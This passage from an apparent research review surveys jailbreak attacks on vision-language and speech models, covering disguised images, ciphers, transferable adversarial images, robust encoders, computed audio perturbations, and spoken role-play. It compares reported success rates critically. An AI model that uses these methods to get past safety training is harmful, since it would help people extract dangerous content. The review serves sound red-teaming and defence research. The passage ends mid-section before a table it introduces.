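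The researchers tried four kinds of target: a caption, a picture of the words, a picture of the object, and a picture containing both. They sent 6,400 queries covering eight forbidden scenarios to LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2. The three picture targets worked significantly better than the caption, which fits with Bailey and colleagues' failure to make an image's vectors imitate a written instruction. An attacker could also reuse one disguised image with many sentences, or one sentence with many images, and so didn't need to compute a new image for every request.

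Gong and colleagues later tested a version of this attack on MiniGPT-4 with LLaMA-2-Chat, using 150 questions that the model had never answered when they were typed. With the dangerous word visible in the picture, the attack succeeded on 28% of questions about illegal activity, 18% about hate speech and 30% about malware. With the word disguised, the figures were 32%, 20% and 30%, so disguising it didn't make the attack less successful. FigStep did better, at 82%, 38% and 86%, but Gong and colleagues created FigStep, and they ran the comparison on a model that Shayegani and colleagues hadn't used.

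### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks often use other AI models to decide what to hide and how. *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a system that combines small manipulations of text and pictures, drawn from a library, against a particular model. It reports success rates above 95% on commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini. *Red-teaming the Multimodal Reasoning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) spreads a request over a chain of factual clues, split between the text and an illustration, so that the model has to work out the subject in several steps. It reports a success rate of over 94% across nine models, 29% better than the best earlier attack tested. *GAMBIT* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cuts a harmful picture into shuffled tiles and presents its reconstruction as a contest that the model is losing. This succeeded on 92.1%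 of 750 requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85.9% with GPT-4o.

The three rates depend on generous definitions of success. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it revealed a useful principle, even if it also explicitly refused. Hu and colleagues had a guard model label each answer safe or unsafe, which doesn't establish whether the answer fulfilled the request. They allowed five attempts, as did Yan and colleagues. All three attacks also use persuasive text, so the rates don't show how much the pictures contributed.

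Azulay and colleagues designed their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, to measure that contribution. They built four picture attacks and gave each a text-only twin:

- A cipher writes the request in invented symbols and supplies a key. The twin uses invented words.
- Object replacement shows a scene in which a harmless object, such as a banana, has taken the place of a dangerous one. The twin does the same to a word in ordinary sentences.
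- Text replacement changes a telling word on a book cover, poster or sign, and leaves the rest of the design to suggest the original. It has the same twin as object replacement.
- A riddle presents a visual analogy whose solution is the missing concept. The twin describes the analogy in words.

Three AI judges scored every answer. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The researchers made up to five attempts per request with every attack except the riddles, for which they tried combinations of several riddles per concept.

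| Attack | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, text | 10.7 | 89.3 | 15.1 | 5.7 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| Cipher, picture | 40.9 | 97.5 | 14.5 | 8.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Replacement, text | 8.1 | 58.8 | 19.0 | 16.9 | 39.0 | 29.5 |
| Object replacement, picture | 4.1 | 52.0 | 45.6 | 11.5 | 41.1 | 35.6 |
| Text replacement, picture | 12.9 | 32.8 | 48.6 | 14.4 | 58.1 | 51.5 |
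| Riddle, text | 39.6 | 67.9 | not reported | 24.5 | 62.3 | 51.6 |
| Riddle, picture | 13.8 | 52.2 | 6.3 | 13.2 | 38.4 | 29.6 |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to pictures. Their headline example, the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5, supports this strongly. On cybercrime requests, the picture version succeeded 72.7% of the time and the text version 6.1%. The overall results are mixed, though. The table allows 23 comparisons between a picture attack and its text counterpart, and the picture did better in 11 and the text in 12. Even some of those 11 are doubtful, because the criterion for text replacement in an appendix is looser and counts partial answers as successes.

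Success rates often differed much more between models than between pictures and text. The picture cipher succeeded on 97.5% of requests with Gemini 3 Flash but only 14.5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same developer. On GPT-5.2 it succeeded on 13 of 159 requests, 11 of them for misinformation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, none of the new attacks did as well as FigStep, which was then more than two years old.

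The puzzles in these attacks look contrived, and developers could train models to treat them as suspicious. That training wouldn't help much against the more natural test in *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), which has 400 pairs of questions and pictures, many drawn from the web. In each pair, something visible in the scene completes the harmful request.

### Failing to recognise a request and failing to refuse it

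When a model answers a harmful request in a picture, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and answered anyway. A simple success rate can't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't show whether an attack failed because of the model's safety training or because the model misread the picture and gave a useless answer.

Azulay and colleagues' judges recorded misunderstandings separately. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 45.8% of attempts with the picture cipher and misunderstood 37.2%, compared with 95.2% and 0.6% for the text cipher. Full compliance was only 13.5% with the picture cipher, up from 3.9% with the text cipher, so misunderstandings replaced most of the lost refusals. Even excluding misunderstood attempts, though, the model complied fully more often with the picture cipher (about 21%) than with the text cipher (4%).

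Claude Haiku 4.5 complied less often with picture riddles than with text riddles. The researchers attribute this to misunderstanding, which rose from 37.1% of attempts with text to 67.8% with pictures. But excluding misunderstood attempts, the model still complied with only about 17% of picture riddles and 35% of text riddles, so something besides misunderstanding must have contributed. Perhaps the picture riddles it could solve concealed milder requests. The researchers also warn that if weak vision defeats some of these attacks, they may succeed more often as models improve, which still seems right.

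The cipher results also contain evidence of a failure to refuse. The researchers told the models to write out the decoded request before answering it. In one published example, GPT-5.2 correctly wrote out a request for tools that harvest email addresses, then listed some. The model had plainly read the request, since its own answer contained it as ordinary text. It is less clear whether the model had also classified the request as harmful, particularly since the request is fairly mild.

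Azulay and colleagues looked for an explanation in the internal vectors of two open models. In Qwen3-VL-32B, they measured activity along a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and is associated with refusal. Harmful text produced the strongest signal, harmful pictures a moderate one, and pictures with a harmless object in place of the dangerous one almost none. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, they converted the vectors at intermediate layers into word probabilities. Words such as "weapon" remained likely even though the picture showed a banana in the weapon's place.

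These findings suggest that a model can infer the dangerous object without activating its tendency to refuse. But they come from different models, and the second test only asked for a one-word description of an object. A model could infer a weapon from a scene without recognising that the user wants help with a crime. Gong and colleagues' data on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 point more towards a failure to recognise harm. When they plotted the models' internal vectors, harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped in FigStep's format.

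Gong and colleagues also tried instructing models to check pictures for harmful text before answering. FigStep's success rate fell from 82% to 64% on CogVLM and from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4, and stayed at 92% on LLaVA-1.5. The models might have checked and found nothing wrong, or they might have ignored the instruction. To find out, a researcher could show a model the same picture in three separate conversations, asking it to transcribe the request in the first, judge whether it is harmful in the second, and respond to it in the third. If the model transcribes the request correctly but calls it harmless, it has failed to recognize the harm. A model that calls the request harmful but still answers it in the third conversation has failed to refuse.

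## Transfer to other models and the image encoders they share

An attacker can use the same image of written text on any model that reads text in images. An image computed on a surrogate model is harder to reuse, because the closed model may differ from the surrogate too much for the attack to work.

An adversarial image is universal if it gets a model to answer many different harmful requests, and it transfers if it works on more than one model. An image can have either property without the other.

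In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish jailbreaks from attacks that force a chosen description. In a jailbreak, the attacker wants a harmful answer but doesn't fix its content beforehand. In a misdescription attack, the attacker decides in advance what the model should report, such as violence in a photograph of a landscape, and manipulates the image encoder to get that report. A moderation system fooled this way might delete harmless pictures or let harmful ones through, but the attack doesn't give anyone forbidden information. Researchers report an "attack success rate" for both, so it is easy to mistake a high rate of misdescription for a high rate of jailbreaks.

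### Jailbreaks that worked only where they were made

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had good reason to expect transfer. Text computed with GCG on open models had also jailbroken GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard, and computed images had long transferred between image classifiers. The researchers collected more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 that they built themselves by combining six language models with three choices of image encoder. They then looked for an image x that minimised

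L(x) = −Σ_M Σₙ log p_M(yₙ | qₙ, x)

Here the qₙ are harmful requests, the yₙ are helpful answers to them, and M runs over the models under attack. This objective includes the requests, unlike Qi and colleagues' objective. The image could start as a photograph or as random noise, and it didn't have to keep resembling its starting point.

Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and the researchers rescaled the ratings to 0–100%. A score of 87.5% means an average rating of 4.5, not that the model answered 87.5% of requests.

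Every image jailbroke the model it was computed on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. Attacking eight models at once took about as many steps as attacking one, and the resulting image worked on all eight. But images computed on one model or on eight did not work on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. The researchers then tested transfer between pairs of increasingly similar models.

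| Model tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Any other model, after an attack on one | Little or no transfer |
| Any model outside the group, after an attack on eight | Little or no transfer |
| Same starting weights, extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% |
| Same model after three passes through its training data instead of one | About 40%, against about 30% without an attack |
| Same starting weights, training split into two stages | No transfer |
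| Near-identical model, after an attack on eight close relatives | Near the maximum, except on the two-stage model |

The attacked models in the third and fourth rows scored about 87.5%, so even close relatives were only partly vulnerable. An attacker with eight close relatives of a target could succeed, but an outsider is unlikely to have that many near-copies of a company's secret model. The result matters more for open models, which people often retrain slightly and release again.

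The two-stage model is the most informative case. It uses the same encoder as the attacked model, and neither training procedure changes that encoder, so both models receive exactly the same vectors for a given picture. The difference is that the two-stage procedure trains the connector (the projection layer between encoder and language model) alone first, then together with the language model. This difference was enough to stop the jailbreak from working on the two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way a model passes image vectors to its language model is critical for transfer.

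They also suggest that the attack has too much freedom. A 512 × 512 image can take roughly 10^2,000,000 forms, so a search can easily find one that exploits the peculiarities of a single model, or of eight. They expected that transfer might require tighter constraints on the image. The size of the space doesn't prove much alone, as with Qi and colleagues' comparison of images and text, but this version of the argument leads to a testable prediction.

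An earlier paper by Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that transferred. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the paper counted any answer without a stock refusal as a success, including nonsense, and didn't report how often the models complied without the image. When they sent the request from one of its published examples to the same model without the image, they got nearly the same harmful answer.

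### Misdescriptions that reached closed models

A few months later, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Their method, M-Attack, makes a model describe a different picture from the one a person sees. It uses three versions of CLIP as surrogates and involves no language model at all. At each step, the software crops a random part of the photograph, enlarges it, and changes the pixels to increase

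average over j of cos(fⱼ(crop of x + δ), fⱼ(x_target)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where the fⱼ are the three encoders and x_target is a whole or cropped version of the picture that the attacker wants described. Because each crop has to resemble the target, the search puts recognisable details into parts of the picture, not just a faint pattern over the whole. Matching the two pictures without cropping brought the surrogates' vectors closest together but transferred worst. As in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, a very good fit to the surrogates didn't help on other models.

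The table gives the percentage of 100 altered images that passed the main test, by how many brightness levels (out of 255) each pixel could change.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| 8 levels | 82 | 46 | 5 |
| 16 levels | 95 | 78 | 29 |

An image passed if its description had a similarity score of only more than 0.3 with the target's description. A stricter test required the description to mention every keyword people had assigned to the target picture, such as "child", "eating" and "cake". At the largest budget, only 13% of images passed this stricter test on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini and 3% on Claude. The attack therefore often put part of the target into the description, but seldom all of it.

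Reasoning before answering didn't protect the models. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on o1, and on Claude 3.7 Sonnet it succeeded 37% of the time without extended reasoning and 35% with it. According to the paper, this is because these models reason only in text, after the same vision components have processed the picture. If those components misidentify an object as a cake, further reasoning won't correct the mistake. The developers have since replaced all of these models, so the rates describe the closed models of early 2025.

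AnyAttack reaches the same goal with less computation per picture after an initial round of training. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on 400 million images to produce the pixel changes directly, so the attacker doesn't need a new search for each picture. They gave the network the CLIP vector of a target picture and trained it to produce changes that, when added to an unrelated photograph, would give that photograph nearly the same vector. In tests on 100 target pictures, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted the target's caption as at least partially relevant to the altered photograph 31% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 38%. The rate for an older attack, AttackVLM, was at most 2%. However, partial relevance is a weak criterion, and these rates, too, only measure how models describe images.

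All of this is consistent with the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues. To cause a misdescription, an attacker needs the target model's vision components to place the altered picture near the attacker's chosen picture. The language model then describes what it has received. A jailbreak has to change which requests the language model refuses, and the vectors that do this in one model may not have that effect in another. Different models can be expected to represent a cake similarly, but there is no comparable reason to expect them to share an accidental pattern that switches off refusals.

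### UltraBreak

UltraBreak, a jailbreak method that Cui and colleagues published in 2026, is a more direct challenge. To test universality and transfer together, they computed a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tried it on other models with many different requests.

They restricted the search in a way Schaeffer and colleagues had thought might help. During optimisation they repeatedly rotated, moved and resized the image, and they penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Fragile patterns that depend on exact pixel values stop working under these changes. The search instead produced coarse shapes resembling letters, which models from different developers may process similarly because many of them learn to read text in pictures. These restrictions make the search harder, but rewarding answers for their meaning rather than their exact words made the optimisation smoother.

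AdvBench is a standard set of harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of them that the model carried out and how much the image added to the effect of the method's wording.

| Model | No attack | Wording alone | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B (surrogate) | 0.4 | 10.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
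| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1 | 2.1 | 30.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.4 | Not reported | 30.4 |

The LLaVA result provides almost no evidence about the effect of images, because the wording alone did nearly as well. But GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer than the surrogate, carried out no more instructions with the wording than without it, so the image accounts for the rise from 2.1% to 30.0%. The attack did transfer, although 30.0% is less than half the rate on the surrogate.

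Cui and colleagues' results call for some caution because they judged answers with the HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues had stopped relying on after finding that it often disagreed with their own judgments. Cui and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.55 on Qwen-VL-Chat, 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. The answers became more harmful, but the average was still low on the last two models.

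A control experiment in UltraBreak helps to reconcile the two papers. When Cui and colleagues removed the restrictions on the image, the attack still succeeded 63.3% of the time on the surrogate but only 2.3% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% on GLM-4.1V, which largely reproduces the earlier failure to transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues were right about the ordinary method and were careful not to claim that no other method could work. Images found by a better-constrained search do transfer between small open models, even when the surrogate is not a near-copy of the target.

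Closed models were more difficult. Cui and colleagues first tested three that were small or old, and left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the companies.

| Model | No attack (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

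The first three models answered an average of 20% of these milder requests without any attack and 32.3% with the image, an increase of only 12.3 percentage points. The image made almost no difference on GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied less often with it than without it.

Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to model size. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target, and they lacked the computing power to use a surrogate anywhere near the size of GPT-5. If they are right, an attacker with more computing power could do better. But the large closed models probably also differ in their safety training and filters, and the experiment can't separate these effects from that of size. There is good evidence that images computed on other models can cause closed models to misdescribe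 the images and can jailbreak small open models, but very little that they can jailbreak the strongest closed models.

### Why a shared encoder is a common point of failure

Jain and colleagues note that a model built on a published encoder such as CLIP's can inherit the encoder's weaknesses along with its abilities. If ten products use the same CLIP encoder with its weights unchanged, a picture that the encoder wrongly encodes as a cake gives all ten the vectors of a cake.

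In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single pattern of small pixel changes that can be added to many different pictures and disrupts many CLIP encoders, as well as VLMs built on them. During the search, they repeatedly selected a few useful surrogates from a large pool of CLIP models rather than using a fixed set. The pattern is meant to cause errors, not to unlock forbidden answers.

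An attack can transfer between models that don't share the exact same encoder. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't disclosed enough about their vision components for outsiders to know how closely they resemble CLIP, yet M-Attack fooled models from all three companies. Encoders trained separately on similar pictures may learn similar features. M-Attack succeeded much less often on Claude, which shows that the resemblance has limits, but these results don't explain why Claude was harder to fool.

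For jailbreaks, a shared encoder matters mainly when the attack depends on the picture's meaning. Shayegani and colleagues' disguised pictures, for example, supply the dangerous half of a request because the encoder misrepresents what they show. An image that exploits a quirk of the connector or language model gains little from a shared encoder, as the two-stage experiment showed.

### Training an encoder to resist small changes

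If a weakness in one encoder affects many products, repairing that encoder could protect them all. The usual approach is adversarial training, in which developers attack the encoder during training and adjust its weights so that the attacks stop working.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) adapted this to CLIP with a method called TeCoA. For each labelled training picture, they used projected gradient descent to find a small change that made CLIP choose the wrong label, then trained the encoder to choose the right one anyway:

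minimise over g the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p(y | g(x + δ))

Here g is the encoder, y is the correct label, and p is the probability that CLIP assigns to that label by comparing the picture's vector with the text vectors of all the labels. However, a label captures very little of a picture, so an encoder can satisfy this objective by mapping every picture of a dog close to the text vector for "dog" while losing details such as the colour of the dog's collar. A language model trained on CLIP's original vectors then receives altered ones that lack some of the detail.

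Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, replaced the label with the original encoder's own output. Their method, FARE, looks for weights that

minimise the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖²

where g₀ is the original encoder. This requires no labels. It also protects ordinary performance, because δ = 0 is one of the permitted changes. If training brings every permitted version of a picture within a distance r of its original vector, the unaltered picture is within r as well, and no two versions are more than 2r apart. Developers can then put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues reported that this prevented third parties from controlling a model's output with inconspicuous changes, and that FARE preserved more of the model's normal performance than TeCoA did, though not all of it.

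Some loss of detail is unavoidable. Suppose two photographs differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel, such as a blank sheet of paper and the same sheet with very faint writing. The picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so FARE requires its vector to be within r of both original vectors. Those two vectors can therefore be at most 2r apart, and r can't be small if the original encoder separated the photographs clearly. With a larger ε, more pairs of real photographs are this close, so an encoder that resists bigger changes loses more of the detail that users want.

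Later work put more computation into the same idea. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) connects a language model to encoders that were already adversarially trained at large scale. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains a CLIP-style model on attacked images from the start, then continues the attacks while teaching the VLM to follow instructions. This second stage can address weaknesses in the connector and language model, which FARE leaves unchanged. Encoder-free models, such as the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, would need something similar because they have no separate encoder to replace.

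### When the attacker can ignore the budget

All of these methods train against changes up to some limit ε, which assumes an attacker who has to stay unnoticed, such as someone who alters a product photo and hopes that neither the shopper nor the shop will see anything odd. Even against such an attacker, training with a limit of 4 levels might leave much of the problem unsolved, because M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 26% to 82% when its limit doubled from 4 levels to 8. The limit also doesn't cover a third party who controls one region of a picture, like the small square in Bailey and colleagues' tests, and can fill it with any colours.

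A user who wants a jailbreak has no reason to stay within the limit on pixel changes. UltraBreak's image consists of visible shapes and doesn't imitate a photograph, so FARE doesn't train against images like it. A robust encoder may still make such an image harder to compute, but the training objective doesn't guarantee this, and an attacker can download an open robust encoder and optimize an image against it directly.

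FARE doesn't defend against pictures of words, because it tries to give every unaltered picture the same vector as before, and a clear photograph of a written request is unaltered. The better FARE does this, the better the model will read the request. A robust encoder may stop Shayegani and colleagues' disguised images, which look harmless but are encoded as dangerous objects, but a user can upload a plain photograph of the object instead.

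## Attacks through speech and other sound

Researchers use the term "audio jailbreak" for three kinds of attack. In the first, a user reads a forbidden request aloud. In the second, the user changes how the request is presented, by putting it in a story or speaking with another accent or emotion. In the third, an attacker uses gradients to compute a change to the sound wave, as in the attacks on images. Anyone with a microphone can try the first two, but the third normally requires access to the model's weights. A filter that checks a transcript can catch a request read aloud, but the transcript omits the speaker's tone, and a computed change to the sound may leave the transcript unchanged.

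### Hiding a sentence in a recording

Attacks using computed sounds predate speech-native models. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the speech recogniser DeepSpeech with full access to its weights. They aimed to make it transcribe a recording as a sentence of their choice by changing the audio so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 slices per second. For each slice it gives a probability for every letter, for a space and for a blank. Software then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks, so many different sequences spell the same phrase. The loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the sequences that spell the target t. Carlini and Wagner looked for the change δ that would

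minimise ‖δ‖² + c · loss(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

where x is the recording and c sets the weight of success against quietness. Whenever they found a change that worked, they lowered the limit τ and carried on until the search failed.

They measured the loudness of each change in decibels relative to the recording's peak. At −20 decibels, the change peaks at a tenth of the recording's amplitude, and at −40, at a hundredth. They tried ten target sentences for each of 100 recordings and got the exact sentence every time, with changes averaging −31 decibels. They compare this to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Attacks with other goals needed quieter or louder changes.

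| Goal | Loudness of the change |
|---|---|
| Turn speech into silence | Below −45 dB |
| Turn speech into a chosen sentence | −31 dB |
| Turn classical music into a chosen sentence | −20 dB |
| Fit in 50 characters per second, DeepSpeech's maximum | −18 dB |

Each extra character in the target required about 0.1 decibels more distortion. Longer recordings were easier to attack, partly because the attacker could keep the sounds that fit the target and silence the rest.

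Random noise too faint to disturb ordinary transcription was enough to undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner could make a change survive noise or MP3 compression by accounting for them when computing it, but the change then had to be about 10 decibels louder for noise and 15 for MP3. None of their recordings worked when played through a loudspeaker into a microphone. CommanderSong, another attack from 2018, did survive playback, but *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) points out that it was tested only on music clips and added a fair amount of noise.

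Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, hid adversarial changes to a recording behind louder sounds that mask them from human hearing. A listening test confirmed that the changes were effectively imperceptible, and the speech recognizer still produced the attacker's chosen sentence every time. They also built changes that survived simulated distortion from playback in a room, which is an easier test than a real room. Later attacks reached commercial devices. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, list one that uses music to interfere in real time with the detection of a wake word, the word that activates a voice assistant.

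### Computed sounds against speech-native models

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, applied the method to jailbreaks. They built four speech-native models at Amazon, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and collected 360 recordings of people reading harmful questions. For each question that a model handled safely, they computed a change to the recording that made the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing and repeating the question. They ran the attack for up to 100 steps, stopping at the first answer that was both harmful and relevant.

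The attack succeeded on 93.4% to 97.0% of the recordings, depending on the model. On average, the changes were 62 to 68 decibels quieter than the speech, so they carried less than a millionth of its energy. They were also roughly 30 decibels quieter than Carlini and Wagner's changes, although the two papers measure loudness differently. Part of the gap may arise because this attack only had to make the model begin its response agreeably, while Carlini and Wagner's had to produce an exact transcript.

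These changes transferred poorly to other recordings and models. When the researchers added one to a different recording, it did no better than random noise. Changes computed on one model succeeded on another between 0% and 19.5% of the time, even though the models had similar designs and training data. On SpeechGPT, an open model from another team, the computed changes succeeded 6.3% and 10.4% of the time, while random noise succeeded 20.3% and 22.2% of the time. The noise had three tries per recording, which gave it an advantage, but the result still shows that random noise is enough to overcome some refusals.

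Noise also worked as a defence. Adding white noise 60 decibels below the speech cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to between 2.9% and 8.1%, and noise 30 decibels below cut it to at most 2.2%. An adaptive attack, designed to withstand the noise, could get past this defence, but it succeeded less often and needed a more audible change. Carlini and Wagner had found the same trade-off with DeepSpeech.

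Some speech-native models are harder to attack with gradients because they convert sound into a limited set of units. SpeechGPT assigns the vector for each short stretch of sound to the nearest of K fixed points:

unit(v) = the i from 1 to K that minimises ‖v − cᵢ‖²

A tiny change to the sound usually leaves the nearest point the same, so the gradient gives no useful direction. In *AdvWave*, Kang, Xu and Li (2024) first searched for a sequence of units that would produce the harmful answer, then computed a waveform whose vectors lay close to the corresponding points. To choose the target wording for each harmful question, they asked the model a harmless question of the same form and used the form of its opening words as the target. They used a sound classifier to steer the added noise towards everyday sounds such as car horns and barking dogs. They report an average success rate 40% higher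 than that of the text jailbreaks they adapted for comparison.

All of these attacks compute a new sound for each request, so a third party can't use them to interfere with someone else's conversation without knowing what the user will say. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) therefore computed sounds that work with many different requests. They found that earlier attacks succeeded much less often when played through a loudspeaker, so they included room impulse responses in the calculation. An impulse response records how a room's echoes alter a short click, and software can use it to predict how any other sound would arrive at the microphone. Including these responses made the attack far more robust to playback than earlier attacks.

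In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) ran such a search without limiting how much the audio could change. The resulting sounds contained snippets of first-person speech with negative or sinister content. The researchers suggest testing whether this speech helps audio jailbreaks transfer between models, since computed images, which mostly contain no text, transfer badly. Degrading the recordings did not reliably weaken their attack, whereas adding noise weakened the attacks in *SpeechGuard*. Speech-like content can plausibly survive noise that drowns out a change 60 decibels quieter than the voice. If so, adding noise mainly protects against third parties who need to stay unnoticed, and is much less effective against users, who have no need to hide the change.

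### Sound and text together

If an attacker can change both the sound and the typed text, testing either one alone may overstate a model's robustness. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, combined a typed harmful request with a string of text tokens, found with GCG, and an altered recording, such as music or an audiobook. They optimized the string and the alteration on eight requests and tested them on 480 others.

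Attacks through text alone consistently did better than attacks through sound alone. The text attacks succeeded on 90.9% of requests with Qwen2 Audio and 59% with Qwen2.5 Omni, but on only 3.0% with Gemma 3N. The researchers suspect that the speech encoder dampens changes to the sound, which they also kept very small. Music worked better than speech as a starting point, possibly because it covers a wider range of frequencies. The words of an audiobook also sometimes steered the model's response away from the request.

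The combined attack on text and sound succeeded 1.5 to 20 times as often as attacks on one input. A success rate can only rise twentyfold if it starts at 5% or less, so the largest ratio is a poor measure of absolute success. The result for Gemma 3N is more useful. The model resisted the text and was only weakly affected by the sound, but became easier to jailbreak when the researchers computed the two together. Computing the text first and then the sound took a sixth to a quarter of the time, but the success rate was on average about 10 percentage points lower.

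### Stories and voices against commercial products

Attackers have no access to gradients for commercial voice products, so they rely on wording and delivery. In 2024, reading forbidden requests aloud to GPT-4o's voice mode mostly failed. Shen and colleagues (2024) instead put the requests into spoken fiction with a setting, a character and a plot. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), who review this work in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, say that more elaborate settings made such attacks more successful.

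Kang and colleagues reported near-perfect success against GPT-4o's speech interface within 30 queries per request. A language model rewrote each request using role-play and persuasive wording, a judge model gave feedback, and an ordinary synthetic voice read out the result. The attack relied on wording rather than on sounds computed with AdvWave's gradient method.

In *Now You Hear Me* (January 2026), Yu, Jin and colleagues tested whether the delivery of a spoken jailbreak matters as well as its story. They took an existing text jailbreak that nests a request inside layers of fiction and had a synthetic voice read it neutrally and in five styles based on research into human persuasion, including authoritative and playfully friendly styles. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

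| Model | Typed story | Neutral voice | Five styles, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4 | 48.1 | 53.7–57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2 | 84.0 | 84.4–88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9 | 56.2 | 76.4–84.6 |

On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the story accounted for nearly all of the attack's success, since the typed version already succeeded 86.2% of the time. On GPT-4o Realtime, a styled voice raised the success rate by 6 to 10 percentage points over a neutral one. The Qwen result is hard to rely on because another table in the same paper gives its neutral-voice success rate as 80.3%, which would mean style had little or no effect. Speech also seems to have disrupted Qwen. It refused in only 13.1% of the failed spoken attempts, and in the rest it stopped early or repeated itself.

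Without the story, tone made almost no difference. An urgent voice raised success on plain requests from 1.0% to 1.6% with GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about two and four more answers out of 300, respectively. In a check with human speakers, an authoritative delivery beat a plain one by 10 percentage points on both models, but with only 20 requests, that was a difference of two answers per model. The paper's highest success rate for a spoken attack, 98.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, came from adding the speaking styles to Kang and colleagues' 30 rounds of rewriting, which reached 89.6% without them.

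The voice safeguards described in OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o mostly concern speakers' privacy and the model's own voice. GPT-4o's text filters also apply to forbidden requests, but framing a request as a story can mislead them, whether it is spoken or written. Qwen3-Omni's design allows a filter on the written answer, which would process the same harmful words regardless of the tone of voice used to elicit them.

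### Accents, emotions and benchmarks

A speaker's accent and emotion can affect whether a model refuses a request, even when the speaker isn't attempting an attack. Feng and colleagues review one study that found certain accents made the SALMONN models less robust, and another that found synthetic non-native accents produced more successful jailbreaks than native ones. A third found that jailbreaks were more successful when emotion was expressed moderately than at other intensities. This could mean that the same assistant protects people differently depending on how they speak.

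Audio benchmarks test for different effects. JALMBench converts existing text requests and text jailbreaks into speech, so it tests whether models still refuse requests when they are spoken instead of typed. Jailbreak-AudioBench and Chat-Audio Attacks vary properties of the sound, such as pitch, speed, accent or emotion. VoiceAgentBench covers assistants that can use tools, where a successful jailbreak may cause an unauthorised action as well as a bad answer.

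### Attacks and defences under the same conditions

These studies used different models, requests and judges, so their rates can't be ranked. In May 2026 Feng and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models under the same conditions. They converted 100 harmful and 100 benign requests to speech and gave the models only the audio. For three of the attacks, a language model first rewrote the request as a conventional text jailbreak, as a role-play, or as one task among several harmless ones. The other two were Best-of-N searches, which count as successful if any of 20 variations works. One search varied the voice, and the other varied the recording's speed, pitch, noise, echo and compression.

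They also tested two defences. VoiceShield is a guard model that classifies speech before it reaches the main model, and the defensive prompt is a written instruction to refuse harmful spoken requests and answer benign ones. The table shows average success rates in per cent, and how long each attack took to prepare and run without a defence.

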